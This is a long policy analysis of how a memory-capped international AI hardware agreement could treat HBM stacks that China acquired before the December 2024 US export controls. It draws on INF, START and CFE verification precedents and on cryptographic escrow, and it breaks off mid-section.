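# Declaring pre-control HBM stockpiles in the baseline of a memory-capped AI agreement

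## High-bandwidth memory, the December 2024 controls and the need for a starting figure

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of stacked dies, thin pieces of silicon that hold data. The stack sits beside a processor and passes data to it much faster than ordinary memory can. Almost all chips for large AI data centres use HBM, and two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it.

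AI chips depend on HBM, so states could limit one another's AI hardware by capping the HBM each side holds. No such agreement exists. One would need a starting figure for each party, and China's would be hard to settle. Chinese buyers acquired millions of Korean-made stacks before US export controls took hold in December 2024. The research group Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, found Korean HBM. Other stacks from the same purchases may still be in storage.

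### From memory stack to AI chip

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon or a whole finished package. An AI chip in the second sense combines one or more logic dies, which do the computing, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the data and moves it in and out. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. The interposer carries thousands of short connections between logic and memory, far more than a circuit board could. Without them, a fast logic die would sit idle much of the time because data would arrive too slowly.

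The Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each and 128 gigabytes (GB) of HBM. The memory comes in eight stacks of 16 GB, each eight dies high, with 2 GB per die. According to Epoch AI, the Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled was largely of this eight-high type and belonged to an older generation, HBM2E.

A memory maker builds and tests each HBM stack before a packaging plant combines it with a logic die, which another company designs and a foundry fabricates. Between the memory factory and the packaging plant, a buyer can keep the stack in a warehouse. DRAM, the type of memory in the stack, loses its data when the power goes off but can still store new data later. A stack bought in 2024 can therefore go into a chip in 2026. Epoch AI assumes this in its model of Huawei's production, where stock left over from the end of 2024 is still going into new 910Cs two years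 later.

Stockpiled HBM is useful only while somebody still makes a chip that takes it. The stockpiled HBM2E does not match the architecture, capacity or bandwidth of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT, so Epoch AI expects Huawei to keep making 910Cs to use it up. Mounting a stack is close to irreversible because the packaging plant bonds it to the interposer, and if the finished package fails its tests, the memory is usually lost too. A count of HBM therefore has to include both loose stacks in storage and mounted stacks that are already part of an AI chip.

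### What a memory cap would limit

A memory cap is an agreed ceiling on the total HBM, in gigabytes, that a party may hold or use for AI. Gigabytes are a better unit than stacks because newer stacks hold more. One thousand 910Cs would count as 128,000 GB. So would 8,000 loose stacks of the same memory, if the parties agreed to count loose stacks.

The parties would have to define HBM carefully. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has 128 GB of memory, but Epoch AI thinks this is probably a cheaper, slower kind related to the memory in phones and laptops. The 950PR's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out, is 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the 910C. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026. If the cap covers only HBM and Epoch AI is right about the memory, none of these chips would count toward it.

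Any cap on holdings needs a baseline, an agreed statement of what each party holds on a set date, against which the parties count later changes. Suppose a party holds S gigabytes on that date and declares B, then honestly records every addition (A) and removal (R). Its recorded holding is B + A − R, while its true holding is S + A − R. The difference remains S − B however good its later records are.

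In a hypothetical example, the cap is 20 million GB and a party declares a baseline of 15 million GB but hides another 100,000 stacks of 16 GB each, or 1.6 million GB. When its declared total reaches the cap, it holds 21.6 million GB, 8 percent more than the agreement allows. A limit on yearly production and imports would avoid this problem because the parties could start counting from zero, but it would not restrict the memory they already had.

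Nuclear inspectors judge a declaration by its correctness and its completeness, and both tests can be applied to memory. A declaration is correct if everything it lists is there, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If China declared 50,000 loose stacks in a Shenzhen warehouse and inspectors counted 50,000, that entry would be correct. But if China also had stacks in an undeclared second warehouse, the declaration would be incomplete, and inspectors wouldn't discover this by counting the stacks in Shenzhen. They can check correctness by visiting the listed sites, but to check completeness they need some reason to look elsewhere or an independent figure for the total.

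The more obvious worry is that parties will hide stock, but they could also have reason to overstate it. If the agreement set each party's cap as a share of its baseline, a party would gain by declaring stacks it did not have. Checking that declared stacks exist would then matter as much as checking for undeclared ones.

### What the US rule covers

"Pre-control" refers to the US export controls of December 2024, which also contain the most detailed legal definition of HBM that negotiators could borrow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued them in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule added entry 3A090.c to the US control list. It requires a licence to send HBM to China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, and BIS presumes that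 it will refuse unless the recipient is a company whose headquarters and ultimate parent are outside those countries. The rule also covers Korean-made stacks through a foreign direct product provision, by which the United States claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools.

BIS defined the controlled memory by its memory bandwidth density, which is bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by the area of the stack in square millimetres, or the area of the package if the stack has its own. The entry covers any memory above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, whether or not it meets the industry standard for HBM. BIS chose density over plain bandwidth so that chip designers could not escape the control by using more, smaller stacks.

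The text of the rule strongly indicates that it covered HBM2E, although some accounts hold that it covered only more advanced memory. In its explanation of the threshold, BIS wrote: "All HBM stacks currently in production exceed this threshold." If the rule had excluded HBM2E, US law would provide no cut-off for the memory that makes up most of the stockpile.

The arithmetic agrees. The 910C has twice the 950PR's memory bandwidth, so 3.2 terabytes per second, and dividing by eight stacks gives 400 GB/s per stack. At that speed a stack would have to cover 200 square millimetres or more to escape the control:

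400 GB/s ÷ 200 mm² = 2 GB/s per mm²

Eight stacks of that size would take up 1,600 square millimetres, more than the 910C's two large logic dies together. An HBM2E stack is much smaller. Assuming a footprint of 110 square millimetres, its density is 400 ÷ 110, or about 3.6, well over the threshold. The true figure may be higher, since Huawei may run the memory below its rated speed.

The misunderstanding may come from a second number in the rule. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets some HBM below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre go to China without an individual licence. Whether HBM2E meets that limit is a closer call. At 400 GB/s, a stack qualifies only if its area is more than about 121 square millimetres, so a somewhat slower or larger stack than the one assumed above could pass. Density, however, is only the first of the conditions:

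- The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country, and no ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country.
- The designer of the finished chip must buy the stacks directly, and the exporter must ship them straight to the packaging site. Sales to distributors do not qualify.
- The finished chip must stay below the US thresholds for advanced processors, apart from some work under a separate temporary licence.

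The last condition excludes chips like Huawei's. The main threshold is a "total processing performance" of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's published speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operand. Epoch AI lists the Ascend 950DT at 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives 8,000. After the controls began, a slow enough HBM2E stack could lawfully enter China under the exception for use in a weaker product, but not in a leading Ascend chip.

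One part of the exception resembles the bookkeeping that a memory cap would need. When stacks go to a packaging site that does not belong to a US or partner-country company, the finished chips must return to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside them and compares the total with the number shipped. If the two differ by more than 1 percent, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before shipping anything more, or report it to BIS within 60 days. This works because the exporter knows both numbers, but nobody outside China knows both for stacks that Chinese companies bought outright. On a million stacks, a 1 percent tolerance would also let 10,000 go missing, enough for 1,250 Ascend 910Cs.

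The rule also distinguishes loose memory from mounted memory. Entry 3A090.c does not cover a package that combines HBM with logic if the package's main function is processing. Such a package falls under the separate entries for processors, or under none if it is not powerful enough. But HBM fixed to an interface die, which only passes data along, still counts as HBM. Negotiators who wanted to count only the memory in AI chips could start from this test, but they would also need a test for which processors are AI chips.

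### When "pre-control" ends

BIS made the rule effective on 2 December 2024 but gave exporters until 31 December to comply with some of its amendments. These include Amendment 31, which rewrote entry 3A090, and BIS named the HBM controls in its list of delayed provisions. A Korean supplier could therefore have shipped HBM2E to a Chinese customer on 20 December without breaching the new entry, provided that no older restriction on that customer prohibited the sale.

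A savings clause, which protects transactions already under way, delays the end for some goods and also covers amendment 31. Shipments aboard a carrier on 6 January 2025, under an actual order, could go ahead on the old terms if they arrived by 3 February. Read literally, the clause protects even a shipment that left on 2 January, after the compliance date, because it would have been in transit on the 6th.

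BIS briefed exporters a week after the rule came out, but its slides, *Revisions/Additions to* (2024), do not match the rule. They tie the 31 December date to sixteen listed companies and to goods covered by two particular provisions, and give everyone else 2 December. Because the rule is the legal text and the slides are a summary, 31 December is the better reading for HBM, and "pre-control stack" here means one delivered to China before that date. A Chinese negotiator could still argue for 3 February 2025, and an American one for 2 December 2024. The choice of date would matter most if buyers rushed to take deliveries in the last weeks before the cutoff.

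A delivery date alone does not always show whether HBM is pre-control stock, because the licence requirement also applies to transfers within China. US regulations define such a transfer as a change of end user or end use inside the same country. If a trader received stacks in November 2024 and sold them to a chip company the following summer, the resale came after the control even though the delivery came before it.

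The HBM entry has stayed on the control list through two years of changes to the rules around it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) revised the neighbouring entry for processors in January 2025. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres and added licence requirements for five more countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) that the new data-centre control does not cover 3A090.c, the HBM entry, which remains a separate item. Tom's Hardware reported in *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* that exports of stand-alone HBM to China were still banned that month, but traders were getting it in by packaging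 it with weak processors. A temporary licence that lets foreign companies handle HBM in China for customers elsewhere expires on 31 December 2026 under the 2024 text.

### Three ways to treat the old stacks

Negotiators could deal with the pre-control stacks in at least three ways. No published proposal appears to argue for any of them in the case of HBM, so the arguments have to come from writing on AI chips or weapons.

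- **Declare every stack.** Each party lists all the HBM it holds, loose or mounted, whatever its age and origin.
- **Count only memory mounted in AI chips.** A loose stack stays out of the account until somebody builds it into an AI chip.
- **Leave existing stocks out and limit new supply.** The parties accept what each side already has and cap only what it makes or imports after an agreed date.

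If the parties declare every stack, or count every mounted one, it makes no difference whether a delivery arrived in November 2024 or the following February. If they exempt existing stocks, they would have to choose either the date of the US controls or the date of their own agreement as the cut-off. The earlier date would bring memory smuggled into China in 2025 and 2026 under the limit, but somebody would have to tell it apart from older stock. The later date would avoid that work but would also exempt the smuggled memory.

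## The case for declaring every stack, mounted or loose

The baseline should include stacks stored in warehouses, even though they do no computing there, because a packaging plant can build them into AI chips at any time after the parties sign. Leaving them out would make the baseline too low from the first day.

Leaving out loose stacks would also make later changes harder to interpret. Suppose China declares 100,000 Ascend 910Cs and nothing in storage, and a year later reports 110,000. The 10,000 new chips contain 80,000 stacks, which could have come from the old stockpile, a Chinese memory factory or smugglers. The United States could not tell which from the declarations. If the baseline had included 80,000 loose stacks, the same change would look like a transfer from storage into chips. (In practice, somewhat more stacks would leave storage than end up in chips, because some packages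 fail.) New chips without a matching fall in storage or a declared purchase would need an explanation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of large-scale AI computing into checking the computing that states declare and making sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips. This gives some support to declaring every stack, because an undeclared stock of loose memory could later supply such a collection.

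The negotiators of US-Soviet missile treaties had a similar problem with missiles in storage, and they chose to list them.

### The INF Treaty's list of missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and gave them three years from its entry into force to destroy the ones they had. A companion document, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, records each side's starting holdings as of 1 November 1987.

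The memorandum separates deployed missiles, meaning those at operating bases or in the areas around them, from non-deployed ones. Across both range classes, the United States had 429 deployed and 438 non-deployed missiles, and the Soviet Union had 857 deployed and 895 non-deployed. A list of deployed missiles alone would have omitted slightly more than half of the 2,619 missiles.

The memorandum's entries for non-deployed missiles cover nearly every situation a loose HBM stack might be in on the day of a count. The Soviet Union listed 144 SS-20 missiles at a storage site in Kolosovo and another 36 "in various stages of manufacture" at its Votkinsk plant. The United States listed 111 Pershing II missiles at a depot in Colorado, 48 cruise missiles at a General Dynamics plant in California, 16 at a repair company in Belgium and 15 in transit. The memorandum gives coordinates for the sites, and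 the parties attached site diagrams. They also recorded the length, diameter and weight of the missile types and attached photographs, so that inspectors could recognise the missiles.

Under the treaty text, reproduced in the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the longest stage of a ballistic missile stored in separate stages counted as a complete missile. A launch canister for an intermediate-range ballistic missile also counted as a missile unless its owner proved to the other party's satisfaction that it was empty. Intermediate-range missiles had to be at listed places or in transit between them, and each transit had to end within 25 days.

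The rule on where missiles could be kept matters for completeness, because an inspector who found one anywhere else had found a violation and did not have to show that the party's total was too high. A memory cap with the same rule would make any stack in an unlisted warehouse a breach, even if the party was well below its ceiling.

The parties also had to keep the list current. They exchanged new figures every six months and reported each destruction within 48 hours. After moving a missile, they had 48 hours to report the route, the times and the means of transport.

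### The baseline inspections of 1988

The November figures were seven months old when the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, so the parties exchanged new ones. The United States declared 2,332 items at 31 sites, including 846 missiles as well as launchers and support equipment. The Soviet Union declared 5,439 items at 130 sites, including 1,846 missiles.

Each side could then inspect all of the other's listed bases and support facilities except missile production plants. These baseline inspections could begin 30 days after the treaty took effect and had to end by day 90. *First American Inspections*, part of an official history of the American inspectors, describes how a visit began. Sixteen hours before a team of up to ten people landed in Moscow, Washington sent the members' names and the time at which the team chief would name the site. Once the chief named it, Soviet escorts had nine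 hours to get the team there. The inspectors first counted the missiles and compared their number and type with the Soviet notification. They could stay for 24 hours.

Between 1 July and 29 August, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31. The Americans did not do a baseline inspection at one Soviet site, the Votkinsk plant, where they set up a permanent watch at the gates instead. A special team from each side also measured examples of the other side's missiles and launchers, and later inspectors used those measurements as their standard.

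The teams recorded 7,681 items, against 7,771 in the two declarations. The gap of 90 may have an innocent explanation, since nobody made a baseline inspection at Votkinsk and the Soviet Union had begun destroying missiles before the inspections ended. By the State Department's count, the parties eventually destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, the same number they had declared in June 1988. This is good evidence that the declarations were correct, but weaker evidence that they were complete. Some SS-23 missiles missing from the Soviet list were discovered later.

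Inspecting HBM would be more intrusive than this. INF inspectors could open only the rooms, vehicles and containers big enough to hold a treaty item, and even a single missile stage was more than two metres long. Under the same rule for HBM, inspectors could open almost every drawer at a listed site. There would also be far too many stacks to count one by one, so they would have to take samples. If 1 percent of the stacks in a warehouse were missing or wrongly described, a random sample of 300 from the declared list would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time:

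1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A sample of this kind tests only the stacks on the list.

### START I and New START

The INF list shrank towards zero because the treaty abolished whole classes of missile. Two later treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, START I (1991) and New START (2010), set ceilings instead, as a memory cap would. Both sides kept forces under these treaties, so they had to update their lists as those forces changed.

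START I required each side to give notice of any change in the data within five days, in addition to updates every six months. The notice listed the number and type of the items, their location and the date. For missiles designed for mobile launchers, it also included the serial number on the missile, which served as a unique identifier. Because a crew could reload a mobile launcher with a missile from storage, START I also limited each side to 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers.

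New START extended the identifiers to all long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Identifiers can expose errors that a count would miss. If the database places a missile at one base and an inspector finds it at another, something is wrong even if both bases hold the right number. Identifiers also stop a party from showing inspectors the same missile twice. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes an extensive database of the numbers, types and locations of the items the treaty limits, with notifications and inspections to confirm it.

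The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty* reproduces the treaty text, which limits each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on or counted for them, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. New START set no ceiling on non-deployed missiles, but the parties still had to declare them. Parties to a memory cap could likewise declare every loose stack, and either apply the ceiling only to mounted memory or give loose stacks a separate ceiling.

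No US-Russian exchange of this kind operates now. On-site inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which ended the data exchanges, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. The two governments were not negotiating in August. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on 19 November without a major breakthrough, the Associated Press reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

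China was not a party to the INF Treaty or either START treaty. The Associated Press notes that China has less reason to accept nuclear limits, since it has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. China would probably have the smaller HBM stockpile too, and might object for the same reason.

The record of these exchanges is nevertheless encouraging. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, START I or New START. He also found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. Washington and Moscow, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. An HBM exchange could likewise begin with national totals and a few sites. But Baker also warns that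 an earlier system for nuclear materials, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

### A declaration for HBM

In an HBM data exchange, each party formally hands over the numbers, types and locations of its stacks. The exchange could use one entry for each lot of identical stacks in one place. The two entries below are invented.

| Field | Loose lot | Mounted lot |
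|---|---|---|
| Maker | Samsung | Samsung |
| Generation | HBM2E | HBM2E |
| Capacity | 16 GB per stack | 16 GB per stack |
| Number of stacks | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Serial range | First and last number in the lot | Serial numbers of the 5,000 chips |
| Place | Warehouse, with coordinates | Data centre, with coordinates |
| Owner | Trading company | Cloud company |
| Loose or mounted | Loose | Mounted, in Ascend 910Cs |

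Both lots hold 640,000 GB. The capacity and number of stacks determine how much counts towards the cap, while the maker and generation allow a comparison with the memory makers' sales records. The serial range would serve the same purpose as the START identifiers, if inspectors can read the numbers inside the stacks or trust the ones on the packaging. If the owner and the company that runs the warehouse are different, the entry should name both.

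Owners would not have to report when they bought their stacks, since all stacks count under this option. An owner of smuggled stacks might still fear that declaring them would lead American investigators to the supplier. The United States could reduce that fear by promising not to use declarations as evidence in export-control cases, although it may not want to forgive smuggling.

Several INF rules would carry over with small changes. A sealed tray from a memory maker would count as full unless its owner showed otherwise, as launch canisters did under the INF. Stacks inside a packaging plant on the day of the count would have their own entry, like the unfinished missiles at Votkinsk. The parties could count partly built stacks by their interface dies, since each stack needs one, much as the INF parties counted missiles by their longest stage.

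It is safer to keep failed packages on the list until inspectors have seen them destroyed, because an owner could otherwise report working stacks as scrap and move them to an undeclared site.

### What American and allied companies would list

Both sides would have to declare their stacks, and the American declaration would probably be much longer. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon would have to list the AI chips they hold, and cloud companies would have to list the chips in their data centres. Micron, the American memory maker, would list finished stacks it had not yet shipped.

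Unsold stock alone could be very large. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that about 700,000 of Nvidia's H200 AI chips were in inventory at the start of 2026. Each H200 has about 141 GB of memory, so the inventory would have contained almost 99 million GB, equivalent to about six million of the 16 GB stacks used in the Ascend 910C.

Chinese negotiators would have few independent figures for checking such a declaration. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped by five large designers have a combined memory bandwidth of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second. This gives a rough idea of how much memory is in chips, but it measures bandwidth, not capacity. The estimate excludes loose stacks and chips from smaller designers such as Groq and Cerebras.

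Many of the loose stacks meant for American chips are in South Korea, or in Taiwan, where much of the packaging takes place. China is unlikely to accept a baseline in which the United States declares only the stacks on its own territory, because Nvidia's suppliers could then hold any amount of memory elsewhere without declaring it, while a Chinese company would have to declare every stack.

The INF Treaty solves only part of this problem. It covered American missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy and Belgium, where Soviet inspectors could visit the bases, and it also covered private companies' plants. But the United States refused to include its allies' weapons. West Germany owned 72 Pershing IA missiles, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised separately to dismantle them once the superpowers had destroyed theirs. A separate promise would not be enough for HBM, because South Korean companies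 make most of the world's supply. South Korea and Taiwan would probably have to make their own declarations, and Taiwan's status would complicate any document that China had to sign.

### When it pays to declare too little or too much

A party's reason to lie depends on how the agreement sets its cap. Suppose a party has 10 million GB of HBM and the agreement is meant to bring it down to 8 million. The cap could be a fixed 8 million GB or 80 percent of whatever the party declares, and an honest party ends with 8 million either way.

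If the party hides 1 million GB, it declares 9 million. Under a fixed cap, it then has to remove only 1 million and keeps 9 million, including the hidden 1 million. Under the percentage cap, its ceiling falls to 7.2 million, so it has to remove 1.8 million and keeps 8.2 million.

It could also invent 1 million GB and declare 11 million. This gains it nothing under a fixed cap, but under a percentage cap the ceiling rises to 8.8 million. If the party can write off the invented stacks as scrap, it can keep 8.8 million GB of real memory.

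| Declaration (million GB) | Real holding under a fixed cap of 8 million GB | Real holding under a cap of 80 percent of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (honest) | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 9 (hides 1) | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| 11 (invents 1) | 8.0 | 8.8 |

Under a fixed cap, then, a party gains only by hiding stacks, and it gains the full amount it hides. Under the percentage cap, it can gain by hiding or inventing stacks, but inventing them gains it four times as much memory as hiding the same amount. Baseline inspections are good at catching invented stacks because inspectors can ask to see them. Having inspectors watch stacks being destroyed also helps. If the party above had to destroy real memory in front of them to get from 11 million GB to 8.8 million, it would lose 2.2 million GB and end with 7.8 million, less than if it had been honest.

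If holdings may grow, parties have an incentive to overstate their stock. Under a cap set at 120 percent of the baseline, each gigabyte a party invents raises its ceiling by 1.2 gigabytes, and the party need not destroy anything. The INF parties had little reason to invent missiles because their final limit was zero. A fixed cap seems preferable for HBM because inspectors could then concentrate on looking for hidden stock. But the parties would have to agree on a number before seeing each other's lists, and each would want a ceiling that suited its own holdings.

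### Secrecy and cryptographic escrow

A rival would learn a great deal from a full list. China might not want to show how many more 910Cs Huawei can make, and Nvidia would not want its competitors to see its memory stocks. Data centre coordinates could also help an enemy choose targets.

Updates would reveal more. Suppose 80,000 stacks leave Huawei's storage in six months, 64,000 of them appear in finished chips, and the rest are listed as scrap. Anyone who reads both declarations can work out that about 80 percent of the assembled chips worked. Companies usually keep this figure, the packaging yield, confidential.

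Governments have accepted comparable disclosures before. Baker notes that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He thinks states are likely to be less willing to accept costly verification for AI, because they currently give AI security fairly low priority. The parties could keep the list between governments, as the United States and Russia did with most of the New START database. AMD would then not see Nvidia's stockpile, but the US government would still see Huawei's.

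Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed another solution in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). A state commits to a complete declaration at the start but reveals the sensitive parts later, as inspections and diplomacy advance. Their example was North Korea, which might refuse to give a full list of its nuclear sites at the beginning of disarmament. Baker and colleagues also prefer declarations that preserve confidentiality, though theirs would cover how AI chips are used.

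The basic tool is a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, but nobody can practically work backwards from the code or find a second file that matches it. For an HBM declaration, the party would write out an entry *m*, add a long random number *r* and compute the code *c*:

c = H(r, m)

It hands over *c* on the day of the baseline and keeps *r* and *m* secret. To open the entry two years later, it reveals both, and the other side repeats the calculation. If the result is *c*, the entry has not changed since the baseline.

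The random number *r* is necessary because HBM entries are easy to guess. HBM has only a few makers and generations, and intelligence agencies may know the likely warehouses. Without *r*, the other side could compute the code for every plausible entry and look for a match.

The party can commit to the whole list with a single code instead of one for each entry. It combines the entries' codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process with the results until one code is left. A list of about a million entries takes 20 rounds, and the party can later prove that an entry was on the list by revealing it along with 20 of the other codes. The party can also add blank entries to conceal how many real ones there are.

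A memory cap also needs a total, which the party could declare openly while the details stay in escrow. Each hash could include the total gigabytes of the entries below it, so that the final hash commits the party to both the details and the total. But opening one entry would then reveal some subtotals for other parts of the list.

The inspectors, not the declaring party, should choose which entries to open. If they choose at random, the party cannot prepare only a few warehouses for their visits. They could also open entries for old HBM2E first and leave newer memory until the information has lost some of its commercial value.

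Escrow would help if an intelligence agency later found HBM in a particular warehouse. The party would have to open its original entry for that site or admit it had none, and it could not backdate one. It might refuse to open the entry or claim to have lost the random number, so the agreement would have to treat either response as a violation.

An entry could still have been false when the party wrote it. The code for an invented lot looks like the code for a real one, and only a visit can show whether the stacks exist. The party might also move one lot between two warehouses and show it twice, unless inspectors visit both at once or can tell individual stacks apart.

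Escrow also cannot prove that the list is complete. A party that left out 100,000 stacks could open every entry, pass every inspection and still have the undeclared stacks. Secrecy makes the omission harder to notice, because the other side cannot compare unopened entries with its own intelligence.

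## The case for counting only memory mounted in AI chips

The main reason to leave loose HBM stacks out of the baseline is that they cannot compute anything until a packaging plant joins them to logic dies. A party with a million loose stacks but only enough logic dies for 25,000 Ascend 910Cs can use only 200,000 of the stacks. Counting the full million in the baseline would overstate the party's AI hardware. The party might even have to scrap working chips to make room under the cap for memory it cannot use.

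Finished chips are also easier to count than loose stacks. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, so an inspector who finds one of these systems in a data centre has accounted for 3,072 stacks, or 49,152 GB, without opening a chip. Running chips also use a lot of electricity and give off heat, unlike stacks in a warehouse. An Nvidia H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts before cooling.

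Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspections of this kind could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because chips are closer to the activity that governments want to regulate. This favours counting only mounted memory, since an HBM stack is closer to that activity once it is part of a chip. But they also argue that chips are easier to track because the supply chain is narrow, and very few companies make HBM, which is a reason to track loose stacks as well.

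Counting only mounted memory would require less of private companies. Owners of AI chips would have to report, but memory traders would not, and Micron could leave out the stacks it had not yet shipped. Nvidia's unsold H200s would still count because their memory is already mounted. South Korea and Taiwan would have less to declare, and China would not have to reveal how many more 910Cs Huawei could build. Governments might therefore accept this count sooner than a full one.

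The drawback is that each party could keep a reserve of any size, and the other side might not know it existed. A party could not openly use its reserve to exceed the cap, because each stack would count once a plant had built it into an AI chip. But it could assemble chips in secret, or leave the agreement and assemble them openly. Suppose a party has 400,000 loose stacks, enough for 50,000 910Cs, and can package 5,000 chips a week. If it left, it could use up the reserve in ten weeks, as long as it had enough logic dies and no packages failed.

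### A draft agreement built around chips

The closest existing text to a rule that counts only mounted memory comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban large AI training runs. They wanted to control how people use chips, not to cap memory, and describe their numerical limits as guesses. Their draft is still useful because it has to specify which hardware a state must declare.

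It defines AI chips as specialised integrated circuits designed mainly for AI computations, and allows for other hardware that people could effectively repurpose. States must declare these chips when they form a "covered chip cluster", which is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them (more than 25 gigabits per second in total), or if they work on the same task.

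An H100 has 80 GB of memory, which gives the memory limit:

16 × 80 GB = 1,280 GB

The memory limit equals 80 HBM stacks of 16 GB each, or the memory of ten Ascend 910Cs. An eleventh 910C in the same building would create a covered cluster. A set of 910Cs would reach the memory limit before the computing limit, because each has more memory than an H100 but less computing power. Scher and colleagues included memory to prevent people from training a large model on many small sets of chips. Apart from that purpose, they consider memory less important than the number of operations a chip can perform per second.

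Each state would have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where available. The state would have to update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

The 120 days look optimistic even by the timetable in the draft's own appendix. Authorities are expected to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but clusters between 16 and 100 could take up to two years. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents on their own, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

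Owners could keep smaller sets where they are, as long as they did not combine them, rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for banned training. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the limit would affect very few individuals. The exemption would matter more for a memory cap. If 1,000 companies each kept ten 910Cs at separate, unconnected sites, their 1.28 million GB of memory would not appear in the register. A cap on all mounted memory would need another way to estimate these holdings, perhaps from sales records.

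Loose stacks do not have to be declared. A stack stores data and does no AI computation, so it is not an AI chip. It cannot be part of a covered cluster either, since a cluster consists of chips. The 400,000 stacks in the earlier example contain 6.4 million GB, 5,000 times the memory limit, yet the warehouse holding them would not be a covered cluster.

Some other provisions come closer:

- **AI hardware.** The draft defines this as all computer hardware for training and running AIs, which might include a loose stack on a generous reading. But the register covers only AI chips and the links between them.
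- **Advanced computer chips.** These are integrated circuits made with manufacturing processes at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre generation. The memory dies in an HBM stack probably qualify. However, the draft restricts sales of such chips only to buyers outside the coalition, unless they are AI chips, and members can trade them freely with one another.
- **Salvaged parts.** Owners may not salvage or resell components from decommissioned AI chips without permission. A stack taken from a dead 910C would therefore face a restriction that an unused stack from the same production run would not.
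- **Production monitoring.** Inspectors would follow new AI chips through production, starting with the fabrication of HBM and logic dies and continuing through packaging. A stack made after the treaty began would be on record from the start. One bought in 2024 left its factory long before any inspector arrived.

Production monitoring also covers "key inputs", and the draft leaves the details to an annex. Negotiators could add loose HBM stacks to that annex. Otherwise, inspectors would notice an old stack only when it reached a packaging plant.

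### The Soviet tanks that moved before the count

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) shows what can happen when a count stops at a boundary that goods can cross. Twenty-two NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed it on 19 November 1990. It limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, but only between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains.

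The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993) defined weapons by their physical features. A tracked armoured vehicle was a battle tank if it weighed at least 16.5 tonnes empty and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn through a full circle. The states of each alliance could together keep up to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles and 20,000 pieces of artillery in the area the treaty covered.

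The treaty exempted weapons in the process of manufacture, which gives some support to a mounted count. A half-built tank did not count towards the limit, and neither did a spare gun. But finished tanks in storage did count. Each alliance could have at most 16,500 of its 20,000 tanks in active units and had to keep any others at designated storage sites. (The START treaties also required the parties to declare missiles in storage.)

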